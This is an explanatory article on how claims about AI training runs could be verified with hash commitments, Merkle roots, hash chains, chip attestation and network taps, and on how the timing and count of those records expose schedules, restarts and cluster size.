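# What hash commitments, attestation logs and verification requests reveal about AI training

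## How training is checked through hashes, hardware reports and challenges

Verification of AI training means checking, from outside, a developer's claims about how it built an AI model. A training run is the long computation that sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. For the largest models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer, called the prover in technical papers, carries out the run and has to show that it is following the rules. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, checks this. In most proposals, the developer gives the verifier short cryptographic fingerprints of its data, reports signed by its chips, and answers to occasional challenges, while the weights, data and code stay in its buildings.

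These records conceal their contents well, but not their number, timing, size, order or origin. An outsider who sees only these details may still be able to work out when a training run started, when it broke down and roughly how large it is. A developer may consider those facts secret too.

### Why both sides need an indirect method

Existing rules rely largely on developers' own reports. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but the developers do the counting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looked at the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking such figures. The temptation to cheat is greater in agreements between states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International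 Agreements About AI Development*, assume that some governments will see a strategic gain in breaking an agreement, so their partners will want more than goodwill.

Companies have a similar problem with each other. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so each wants a neutral check that the others have slowed down too.

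Developers refuse the simplest check, which would be to let an inspector read everything, because anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training, and the code and data show how to build the next one. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes the worst case on both sides. The verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal weights, code and training data, and the developer is a similar alliance trying to break the rules undetected. A procedure that works in this case cannot depend on either side's honesty.

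### One checkpoint, from disk to verdict

A developer training a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a crash. At two bytes per weight, each copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The developer often also saves the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight.

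The developer then puts the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short output (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). Changing one bit of the input produces an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The developer sends the 32 bytes to the verifier, who stores them and notes the time. These bytes are a commitment to the checkpoint. They let the verifier check later that it hasn't been changed, while the developer keeps it private for now.

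The verifier may wait weeks before picking this commitment at random and issuing a challenge, a request that the developer produce or prove the data behind it. To respond, the developer must have kept the file or be able to recompute it. Keeping the weights from 100 consecutive steps would take 81 terabytes at this model size, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider modest compared with the storage such clusters already have.

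The file goes into an evaluation environment, an isolated facility that releases only an agreed result. Cankaya's draft places this facility on the developer's premises, where challenges arrive over a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. The draft's example is a user's request to a finished model, but a checkpoint would be handled the same way. Each party brings a computer it trusts. Both computers confirm that the file's hash matches the commitment, then repeat the computation. For a checkpoint, that means starting from an earlier committed checkpoint, training on the data the developer declares, and checking whether the result is the later checkpoint. If the two computers' results agree and show nothing wrong, little more than the challenged hashes needs to leave the facility.

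The check can also fail in several ways. If the file is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. If the two machines give different results, no result is released. Accidental mismatches are a concern because chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing exact repeatability adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to running time for a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips.

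Random sampling keeps the verifier's work small. If 1 percent of a run's segments are false and the verifier challenges 300 segments at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This calculation holds only if the developer committed to every segment before learning which ones the verifier would pick. The scheme therefore has to record nearly the whole run, even though the verifier checks very little of it.

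### Binding, hiding and the random value

A commitment must be binding, meaning that the developer cannot find different data that fits it after sending it. It must also be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the data from it. A hash function makes the commitment binding, but it hides the data only when the data is hard to guess.

Suppose a developer commits to a learning rate, the setting that controls how fast the weights change, and there are a thousand plausible values. An outsider can hash all of them on a laptop in well under a second and look for the match. This method doesn't work on checkpoints from the middle of a run, but it does work on public datasets. It also works on initial weights if the developer generates them by a well-known rule from a random seed such as 42, because the outsider can generate the same weights for each likely model shape.

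The cure is to mix in a long random value *r* before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ x)

Here *x* is the data, ‖ means joining end to end, and *H* is the hash function. Because *r* contains 256 random bits, trying every possible value is infeasible. The developer keeps *r* secret and reveals it only when answering a challenge. Using a new *r* for each commitment also hides repeated files. Otherwise, committing the same file twice would produce the same 32 bytes, and anyone comparing entries would notice.

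Designs do not always specify a random value for their commitments. The opening commitment in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' paper combines hashes of the model's architecture, dataset and initial weights, and the printed formula contains no random value. Their overview diagram also lists the architecture hash as public. Unless the architecture description itself contains something unpredictable, an outsider could hash likely architectures and compare the results with the public hash.

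### Merkle roots and hash chains

A single hash of an 810-gigabyte file has a practical drawback: to check any part of the file, the verifier's machine needs all of it. A Merkle root, one hash that commits to many items and allows a separate check of each, removes the problem. With eight chunks of data the developer hashes each chunk, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

```
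h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8      (hashes of the eight chunks)

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)    h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)    h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8)

h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)    h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)

root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

To prove that chunk 3 belongs to the root, the developer supplies the chunk together with h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3, h34, h1234 and the root in turn, and checks that the result matches the root it received earlier. With eight chunks, a proof needs three extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of chunks adds one more. A proof for the 810-gigabyte checkpoint, cut into one-megabyte chunks, needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. Each chunk should have its own random value, because the proof for chunk 3 discloses h4.

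*Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026) treats a Merkle tree as a kind of vector commitment. The key property of a vector commitment is position binding, which means the developer cannot open the same position to two different values. In practice, the developer shares the root in place of files that are too large or too secret to send. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, puts the Merkle roots of checkpoints, optimizer states and training data on a blockchain and keeps the objects themselves elsewhere.

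Roots fix what is in each checkpoint but not the sequence of checkpoints. For that the developer links them in a hash chain, in which each new value includes the one before:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ Cₜ)

where *Cₜ* is the commitment at step *t*. Removing or swapping an old entry changes every value after it, so a verifier who holds the latest value will notice. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind and is frank about its limits: the ledger makes tampering evident but does not prove that anyone carried out the computation correctly. The ledger's final fingerprint also includes the number of recorded entries. That count is useful to an auditor and discloses how often the developer made a record.

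A developer could also chain together consistent commitments to a training run that never took place. Several designs therefore add a source of evidence that the developer doesn't control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, which are devices on the cables that hash all data entering and leaving a data centre.

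### Attestation reports

A commitment fixes data but does not show which machine produced it. An attestation report is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which device it is and what firmware or software it runs. Ansari describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip. NVIDIA burns secret keys into the chip during manufacture, the chip checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, and a protected area of the server's main processor verifies the report. A verifier would normally send a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that the developer cannot pass off an old report as new.

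Some parties have more reason than others to trust such a report. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting held that May, explains that remote attestation can show that the code on a chip has not been tampered with and that the expected model is loaded. But attestation requires trust in the chip's maker, protects poorly against an attacker with physical access, and does not yet suit the largest training runs. For two rival states, trust in the maker is probably the hardest part to accept, since the maker is likely to be under the jurisdiction of one of them.

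### What the records leave in plain view

Even if a developer does all this properly and encrypts every record, encryption does not hide when a message arrives, where it comes from or, without padding, how long it is. Metadata here means the count, timing, size, order and origin of records, as opposed to their contents. An observer is anyone who sees this metadata. The invented log below shows one day as an observer without any keys would see it.

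| Entry | Received | Length | Sending machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00:10 | 96 bytes | A |
| 2 | 02:10 | 96 bytes | A |
| 3 | 04:10 | 96 bytes | A |
| 4 | 06:10 | 96 bytes | A |
| 5 | 08:47 | 61,440 bytes | B |
| 6 | 10:52 | 96 bytes | A |
| 7 | 12:52 | 96 bytes | A |
| 8 | 14:52 | 96 bytes | A |
| 9 | 16:52 | 96 bytes | A |
| 10 | 18:52 | 96 bytes | A |

The short entries come every two hours, as regular checkpoints would. The one due at 08:10 never arrives. At 08:47 a different machine sends a message 640 times as long, and the short entries then resume at two-hour intervals, but 42 minutes later than the old schedule. A network fault probably wouldn't cause this shift, because entries after the fault would still arrive at ten past the hour. Most likely, training stopped between 06:10 and 08:10, the developer restarted its machines and sent a batch of fresh attestation reports, and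 training resumed at about 08:52. If it resumed from the 06:10 checkpoint, the whole cluster lost two hours and 42 minutes of training time. One day of entries isn't enough for the observer to tell a crash from planned maintenance.

Little published work measures what commitment logs give away in this manner, but a related experiment suggests how much an outside signal can reveal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into an AI chip. A detector trained only on recordings of the chip idling and answering users caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. This is useful to a verifier, but it also means that a measurement containing no weights, data or code revealed what kind of work the chip was doing.

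Cankaya's draft treats timing as a possible leak. The taps send no timestamps, and equipment under the developer's control may forward hashes in batches or at random moments. This is meant to stop a tap that the verifier has rigged to leak secrets through small delays. The timing of honest records is a separate leak, though the same batching would blur it.

How much an observer can learn depends heavily on who it is. The verifier sees the most. It knows when each commitment arrived, what challenges it sent and how quickly the developer answered them, and it can choose its challenges to learn more. A rival state may be the verifier, or it may be intercepting network traffic, in which case it sees encrypted messages with their times, lengths and directions. Whoever hosts the log sees which machines write to it and which entries people look up, and so may learn what the verifier is interested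 in. A chip vendor need not see the log, but if the verifier checks attestation reports through the vendor's online service, the vendor learns which chips were checked and when. The public sees nothing if the arrangement is private. If the developer posts its hashes to a public ledger, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, anyone can study the times and counts, including competitors, and the developer cannot withdraw the hashes.

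### How far verification has got by December 2026

Nobody appears to be running such a scheme on a frontier training run. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) states flatly that the tools are not ready to deploy. David disclaims expertise, but specialists give much the same picture. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published a week earlier, that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. In April, Ansari classed cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

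Work on verifying finished models is further along than work on verifying training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) sees growing interest in verifying inference first and says that training is arguably more demanding to verify. The two areas overlap at the checkpoint. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to a checkpoint, an auditor chooses a test, and the developer must prove that it ran that test.

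Amodo is building a hardware pilot with network taps on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. This is far smaller than a large training run; Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips. Amodo's article also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, around mid-2029, and listed thirteen open problems. Their design relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word and are now common among frontier models. The estimate is uncertain and may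 be too cautious. Cankaya, having underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs would be usable, has since called version 0.2 of the system draft outdated.

No verification scheme is in use, so there are no real verification logs to study, and estimates of what one would reveal have to come from calculation and ordinary training records. It also means designers can still decide when records are sent, how long they are and who receives them.

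## What each proposed scheme puts on record

Five published designs cover most of what a developer might have to send to a verifier. They differ mainly in the event that produces a record. In the oldest design, chips make records at random moments. In two others, each training step or group of steps produces records. The remaining two tap cables and make a record each time a set number of packets passes. An observer can therefore count these events by counting records, regardless of what the records contain.

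### Snapshots at random moments

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips log their own activity. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and give each chip one. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would occasionally freeze the chip briefly, copy the shard to the developer's storage and compute a hash of it. The timing has to be random, because a developer who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just before.

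The shard stays with the developer, and only the hash is meant for the verifier. Shavit proposes two ways to deliver the hash. The firmware can store it in a part of the chip's memory that no other software can write to, where an inspector will find it later, or the chip can sign it and send it directly to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip must wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. Chips in a training run depend on each other's results, so a slow server could delay the whole cluster.

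If the hashes stay on the chips, the verifier sees nothing until it inspects some of them, and then it sees only the hashes on those chips. Catching the largest runs takes few inspections. In Shavit's example, a verifier has to inspect about 60 of a developer's 100,000 chips each year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. If the hashes go to the server instead, the verifier has a running log of every monitored chip. Each chip signs with its own key, so the verifier can also tell which chip made each entry.

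The example assumes that each chip records an average of 0.1 snapshots per day. At that rate, about 95 percent of chips would record at least one snapshot within 30 days (1 − e⁻³). Shavit wants the rate as low as detection allows, since each snapshot interrupts training. At the example rate, the 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would send about 1,640 hashes a day, or one every 53 seconds. Shavit does not calculate the daily total.

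The number of these hashes depends on how many chips are monitored and for how long. Nothing in the training process triggers them, so a developer who saved checkpoints twice as often would not change the number. The count may also leave out part of the fleet. Shavit sees no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until someone finds a way.

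A hash of one shard proves little by itself. For each snapshot, the developer also reports hashes of a training transcript, which consists of the run's settings, ordered data and intermediate checkpoints. Shavit suggests that the firmware could log a hash of the settings and data when training starts, so the developer can't invent a matching history afterwards. These hashes can link chips that otherwise look unrelated. If 2,000 chips report snapshots with the same settings hash, the verifier can infer that they probably worked on the same run. Adding a new random value to each report would prevent this.

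Shavit is not entirely clear about how many transcripts the developer has to report. Under the overview, the developer reports one whenever any chip logs a snapshot, but a later note mentions only the chips that the verifier samples. A designer would have to choose between the two versions, because 1,640 reports a day reveal much more about a developer's activity than a few dozen inspections a year. In both versions, the verifier learns exactly where the inspected hashes came from, because inspectors compare each chip's serial number with an international directory of chip owners.

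### A record for every training step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tie their records to training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data, and then the training algorithm updates all the weights.

Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the architecture, data and initial weights. It can add a hash of its claims about the run, such as a maximum number of steps or amount of computation, and these limits are public. The verifier then picks random items from the committed dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it did so correctly. This "genesis proof" shows that the commitment belongs to a real computation on real hardware, and its result is the first link in the chain of records.

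After that, every step adds to the chain. While the chips train the model, a parallel process computes the Merkle roots of six tensors in each layer. A layer is one of the stages that data passes through in a model, and a tensor is a block of numbers. The six tensors are the layer's input and output, the output of its attention mechanism, and the queries, keys and values from which the mechanism computes that output. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots from about 35 gigabytes of data.

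What the developer does with the 756 roots varies from one part of the paper to another. In the overview diagram, and in an appendix that works through a small example, the developer publishes each root separately. The example is a two-layer model on two machines. One training step puts nine of the developer's roots on the public record, along with two from the device that watches the link between the machines. A later appendix sets out the protocol formally and has only one root for the whole step, which covers all the committed tensors and the optimizer state. A fingerprint of the step's network traffic goes with it. Each link in the chain is then

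anchorₜ = H(label ‖ anchorₜ₋₁ ‖ Com(wₜ) ‖ hₜ ‖ t)

where *Com(wₜ)* is the single root, *hₜ* is the traffic fingerprint, *t* is the number of the step, and the label is a fixed piece of text that stops anyone from reusing the hash for another purpose.

The table compares the two versions for a model with 126 layers and a run of 100,000 steps, the length Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use to estimate the resources needed for challenges. The totals are not in their paper. They are calculated at 32 bytes per value, and the column for separate roots excludes the traffic hashes.

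| | Every root published separately | One root and one traffic fingerprint per step |
|---|---|---|
| Values per step | 756 | 2 |
| Bytes per step | about 24,000 | 64 |
| Values in the whole run | 75.6 million | 200,000 |
| Data in the whole run | 2.4 gigabytes | 6.4 megabytes |

Other passages leave unclear which version the paper intends. According to the main text, an outsider could infer the number of layers from the length of the chain, which would be possible only if each layer left its own entries. But the appendix on costs describes a published chain with one entry per step. The single root looks like the clearly better design. Joining 756 roots into one tree adds ten hashes, or 320 bytes, to the path that links a challenged tensor to the published value. The separate roots could then stay private, and the checks would probably work just as well.

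Both versions add a new link at every training step, so the links stop when training pauses. If the 100,000 steps took 60 days, a link would be added about every 52 seconds. Shavit's 16,384 chips would produce hashes at almost the same average rate, but at random times.

The chain contains step numbers but no clock times. Observers get the times from the public ledger or by noting when new entries appear. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also sketch a variant for developers who can't store the data behind a whole run. It divides the run into windows and closes each one with a signed public certificate that sets deadlines for answering challenges about that window. This variant adds a second set of dates to the record.

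A device on the network between the machines produces the traffic fingerprint. It can be a tap that the verifier owns, which is the stronger option, or a programmable network card, which is easier to install in existing clusters. The card signs its reports with its own identity key, which makes them more credible but also shows which card sent them. Another problem is knowing which connection carries which part of the traffic. One suggestion in the paper is for the device to publish what it detects about this, which would put a partial map of the cluster's wiring on record.

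Some of these disclosures are deliberate. A developer might try to hide computation by training for more steps than it declares. To catch this, the verifier compares the number of links in the chain with the number of exchanges between machines that the tap has observed. A scheme that hid the step count would need another way to catch extra steps. Each proof about a step also includes a public running total of the computation, so the verifier can see whether the run has passed its declared limit. In the formal version, the planned number of steps and the training schedule are public from the start.

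The size of the records gives away less. The root of a 67-megabyte tensor is as long as the root of a 4-megabyte one, and a combined proof takes up about 200 kilobytes however large the model is. Only the version with separate roots has messages that grow with the number of layers. Extending the design to mixture-of-experts models would add at least one more root per step, to fix which parts of the model processed each token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

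*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that keeps a coarser record of training steps. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. The provider acts as the developer and the customer as the verifier. The customer chooses the data and settings but never sees the weights.

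AFTUNE divides the training run into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. The provider hashes only the values on the edges of each block. The edges between groups of layers hold the activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) and the gradients (the corrections that pass back), while the edges between groups of steps hold the weights and the optimizer state. The provider can recompute everything inside a block from these values if the customer asks.

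The paper's illustration shows a block of four layers and three steps. With blocks of that size, fine-tuning a 32-layer model for 900 steps would produce 2,400 blocks, whereas recording every layer at every step would produce 28,800 entries. Larger blocks would shorten the record further, but the check takes place in a secure area of the provider's processor, and a whole block has to fit in its memory. Larger blocks also make a check of a given share of the run less likely to find a fault.

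The customer receives the hashes during the run and can ask for a check afterwards. Jin and colleagues consider the volume of hashes only as overhead, which they call negligible. How much the customer could learn from that volume depends on what it already knows. The customer supplied the data and settings, so it can estimate the number of steps, but it may not know how many layers a proprietary model has. It would have to find out to use AFTUNE, because the customer selects blocks by their range of layers and steps. The customer could also tell from the hashes' arrival times how fast the provider's machines work.

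### Hashes of passing traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the network traffic that enters and leaves the data centre, without changing the training software. Each time a set number of packets has passed, their device hashes the packets' contents and sends the hash to the verifier over a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the developer an identical copy, so the developer can check that only hashes are being sent. Both sides record when each hash arrives, which is shortly after the packets passed because the device re-times what it sends.

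To work out how much storage this would take, Cankaya and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a data centre's 100,000 chips do nothing but answer users, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The data centre sends each token in a separate message of about 200 bytes. Each message travels in its own frame, the unit in which a local network carries data, and the device hashes every frame.

```
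100,000 chips × 2,000 tokens a second     = 2 × 10⁸ tokens a second
one token per frame, one hash per frame   = 2 × 10⁸ hashes a second
× 31,536,000 seconds in a year            = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year
× 32 bytes per hash                       = 2.0 × 10¹⁷ bytes a year

= 200 petabytes a year
```

The developer would also have to keep the original messages, another 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues call these figures a pessimistic upper bound because a real system would put many tokens in a frame and many frames under one hash.

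They present the calculation as a question of storage, but it also shows what the hash count measures. If the device makes one hash for every *g* frames, then the number of hashes in any period is

n = F / g

where *F* is the number of frames that passed. The two sides agree on *g* in advance, and the design of the device is meant to be public. Anyone who can count the hashes can therefore multiply by *g* and get the traffic.

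If the verifier counts 200 million hashes a second in the afternoon and 80 million at four in the morning, then under the assumptions above, the data centre is producing the same numbers of tokens, and demand has fallen by 60 percent. Having each hash cover 100 frames cuts the yearly total from 200 petabytes to two and the counts to 2 million and 800,000 a second, but the drop is still 60 percent. For a company that charges by the token, the hash rate is close to a live sales figure. The estimate is rougher if the number of tokens per frame varies, but the verifier can still follow the rise and fall of traffic.

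Cankaya and colleagues point out that hashing each frame separately also makes its contents as easy to guess as a learning rate. A frame with one token in a standard wrapper has only about 200,000 possible versions, unless the message includes something unpredictable, such as an exact time. Hashing 100 frames together protects the contents but still reveals the traffic count.

A data centre used only for training may produce few hashes for long periods, because the heavy traffic runs between its own chips and never reaches the taps. A copy of the weights leaving the building would then stand out as a burst of hashes. An 810-gigabyte checkpoint fills about 540 million full-size frames of 1,500 bytes. At 100 frames per hash, that makes 5.4 million hashes, spread over about 65 seconds if the checkpoint leaves on a single link of 100 gigabits a second. Training data copied in from elsewhere would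 leave a similar trace. A developer could avoid both bursts by storing the checkpoints and training data inside the monitored area, or hide them by filling the quiet periods with dummy traffic.

In the system overview, Cankaya considers two ways to use such taps to check training. One is to draw the monitored boundary around the entire cluster, which produces few records during training. The other is to tap the internal links that carry checkpoints and traffic between chips. These links are so fast that the taps would probably have to sample the traffic at random. Hashes from internal taps would follow the timing of the training steps, much like the chain that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. The draft doesn't choose between the two, so it is not yet known what its records would show about a training run.

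Taps also reveal where traffic comes from. Cankaya and colleagues expect a large data centre to need many devices, perhaps one for each pod (a group of chips with its own connection to the outside). If every device has its own fibre, the verifier can see which pods are busy. In Cankaya's overview, the developer and verifier negotiate the size of each monitored unit. Larger units would hide more of how the developer divides its work.

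### Public labels for ranges of hashes

If a tap cuts traffic into equal groups of packets, the groups won't necessarily start and end where files do. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 frames per hash and one token per frame. If the model gives a 120-token answer and then a 70-token one, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The verifier sees only the hash, so it can't tell whether the hash covers part of a conversation, a software update or a checkpoint. It would have to challenge long stretches of hashes to be sure of getting complete files.

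Cankaya's overview deals with this through a manifest, a list in which the developer states what each range of hashes contains. The private version goes down to individual tokens and samples of the model's internal calculations, and only the evaluation environment sees it. The developer may also give the verifier a "public" version, which is not open to the wider world, with broad labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download". The verifier doesn't have to trust these labels, because the evaluation environment can check them against the data.

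These labels let the verifier target its challenges, for instance by asking only for files. But they also turn a count of traffic into a list of activities, each with a beginning, an end and a size. Suppose each hash covers 100 full frames, and the developer labels a range of 5.4 million hashes as one file transfer. The verifier can then calculate that the file is about 810 gigabytes, the size of a Llama 3.1 checkpoint. Without the label, the same hashes could have come from thousands of unrelated messages.

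A label can also reveal how many requests a developer receives. One of Cankaya's examples identifies a response by the number of the user's request. If the developer numbers requests in order, a verifier who sees one such label today and another tomorrow can subtract to find how many requests came in between. Random identifiers would work equally well for the verifier without revealing the count.

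The overview says the taps could also be combined with memory challenges, in which a machine has to show quickly that it holds certain data. These challenges would leave their own commitments. Cankaya also lists rules that rival states might agree on, including one that would require developers to commit to every checkpoint with at least one independent body. That rule would add a record each time the developer saved the model, independently of the taps.

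### The five designs compared

Every hash has the same length, so the size column below shows whether an observer can learn anything from the length of a message or of a labelled range of hashes. Two designs have two rows each because what an observer sees depends on which version is used.

| Scheme | What the count follows | Timing | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, hashes stay on the chip | Running time of the inspected chips | Nothing visible until an inspection | Fixed | Serial number of each inspected chip |
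| Shavit, hashes go to a server | Number of monitored chips and their running time | Random moments | Fixed | Signing key of each chip |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, separate roots | Training steps multiplied by layers | Every step | Grows with the number of layers | The developer, plus each tap or network card |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one root per step | Training steps | Every step | Fixed | The developer, plus each tap or network card |
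| Jin and colleagues | Blocks of layers and steps | During the run | Grows with the number of layer groups | The cloud provider |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Packets entering and leaving the data centre | Continuous while traffic flows, after a short delay | Fixed | Each tap, and so possibly each pod |
| Cankaya, with public labels | Packets, plus the number of files and responses of each kind | As above, plus the start and end of each labelled item | Size of each labelled item | Each monitored unit |

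## Inferring schedules, restarts and cluster size from the timing of commitments

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that an outsider could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale from their scheme's public metadata. Their security analysis lists more of what becomes public, but it omits the times at which entries appear. Those times show when a run started, how fast it is going, how many times it has broken down and, often, when it enters a new phase. The breakdowns also give a rough estimate of the cluster's size. No published paper appears to make this estimate, so the cluster sizes here are new calculations from published failure counts, and all of them assume that the log covers a single run.

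### Start, pace and finish

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the opening commitment gives an observer notice of a run before it starts. The first link in the chain then has to wait for the genesis proof, which covers one training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, or 25 minutes on 16,384. A short wait before the first link would suggest that the developer has thousands of chips, unless it chose to prove a smaller batch. A long wait could just mean that the developer was in no hurry.

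Once the chain is growing, two links are enough to find the pace. If step *a* appears at time *tₐ* and step *b* at time *t_b*, then

step time = (t_b − tₐ) / (b − a)

Suppose step 12,000 appears at 09:00 and step 12,900 at 14:00, with no long pause in between. The 900 steps took 18,000 seconds, or 20 seconds each. If the two timestamps are off by ten seconds in total, the error is only about a hundredth of a second per step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) also reports 20 seconds as the normal step time for training at Meta. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes another scheme that transcribes every training step, so the same calculation would work if an observer could see the entries as they are made.

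An observer who also knows the planned number of steps can forecast when the run will end. At 20 seconds each, 100,000 steps take 23 days without interruptions, or a little over 24 if interruptions take up 5 percent of the time. The observer could make this forecast on the second day, although a later change of pace would make it wrong. Competitors would probably want the forecast because it would help them estimate when a new model might come out.

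Schemes with fewer records reveal less about timing. *OVIG* fixes the number of training steps before training begins, so anyone who knows this number and the start and end times can calculate the average step time, but no finer timing detail. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer records one Merkle root on a ledger at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Developers typically train large language models on most of their data only once or a few times, so a months-long run would leave very few entries.

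The end of a run can be harder to recognise than the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the verifier sign the last link, which shows that the run has ended. Without such a signature, the observer has to wait until the gap in commitments is too long for an ordinary restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 chips that kept unproductive time to 50 minutes at most, but it also mentions a hang that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Half a day without commitments would therefore be fairly good evidence that a run has ended.

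### When the pace changes

Some phases of training a large model change the step time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3, describes one such schedule. Meta began with 4 million tokens per step, soon doubled this to 8 million, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion tokens. A step with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long on the same chips, so an observer would have seen the interval between links double at around step 359,000.

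Later, Meta lengthened the passages that the model reads at once from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, in six stages that used about 800 billion tokens, or some 50,000 steps. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length. A rough calculation from the model's dimensions suggests that steps at the longest setting would take up to 60 percent more time than steps at the shortest, if the number of tokens per step stayed the same. Step times would therefore jump with each increase in length and stay level in between.

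Other decisions don't affect the timing because they don't change how much arithmetic a step needs. For example, Meta added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages to the data during the run, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end.

A change in training speed can also have more than one explanation. Meta ran the model on about 8,000 chips at 43 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and on about 16,000 chips at 41 percent, with the same number of tokens per step. Moving from the smaller setup to the larger would make steps about 1.9 times faster, and an observer might think the batch had been halved. Wan and colleagues describe a training phase in which the passages get longer while the developer adds machines, so the two effects on speed could partly cancel out. The number of restarts can help tell these explanations apart, because a cluster twice the size should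 break down about twice as often.

An observer could also detect software improvements from the timing of commitments. In the two ByteDance runs, engineers kept replacing the training code with faster versions, and by the end the chips were working 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start. If nothing else changed, steps became 20 and 37 percent shorter. Each improvement came with a restart, so an observer would see a pause followed by commitments at shorter intervals, and could estimate the speedup from the new code.

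Some changes in timing are noise. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. An observer should therefore wait several hours before concluding that a new phase has begun. Meta noticed that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because chips slow down in the midday heat. Averaging over hundreds of steps should make this difference measurable, and the hour at which steps are slowest would then roughly indicate the data centre's longitude.

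### Telling a restart from other pauses

Most large training systems are synchronous, meaning that all the chips have to finish a step before any of them can go on. If one chip fails, the whole run stops, every machine reloads the last checkpoint, and training repeats the steps since then. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds, the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a chip fails just after step 41,270. If recovery takes ten minutes, the log would look like one of these two columns:

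```
Step       Developer publishes     Developer publishes
           only new steps          repeated steps too

41,270     10:14:40                10:14:40
41,201                             10:25:00  (again)
 ...                                ...
41,270                             10:48:00  (again)
41,271     10:48:20                10:48:20
```

The right-hand column shows that the last checkpoint was at step 41,200. After a few restarts that all go back to a multiple of 100, the observer can tell how often the developer saves checkpoints.

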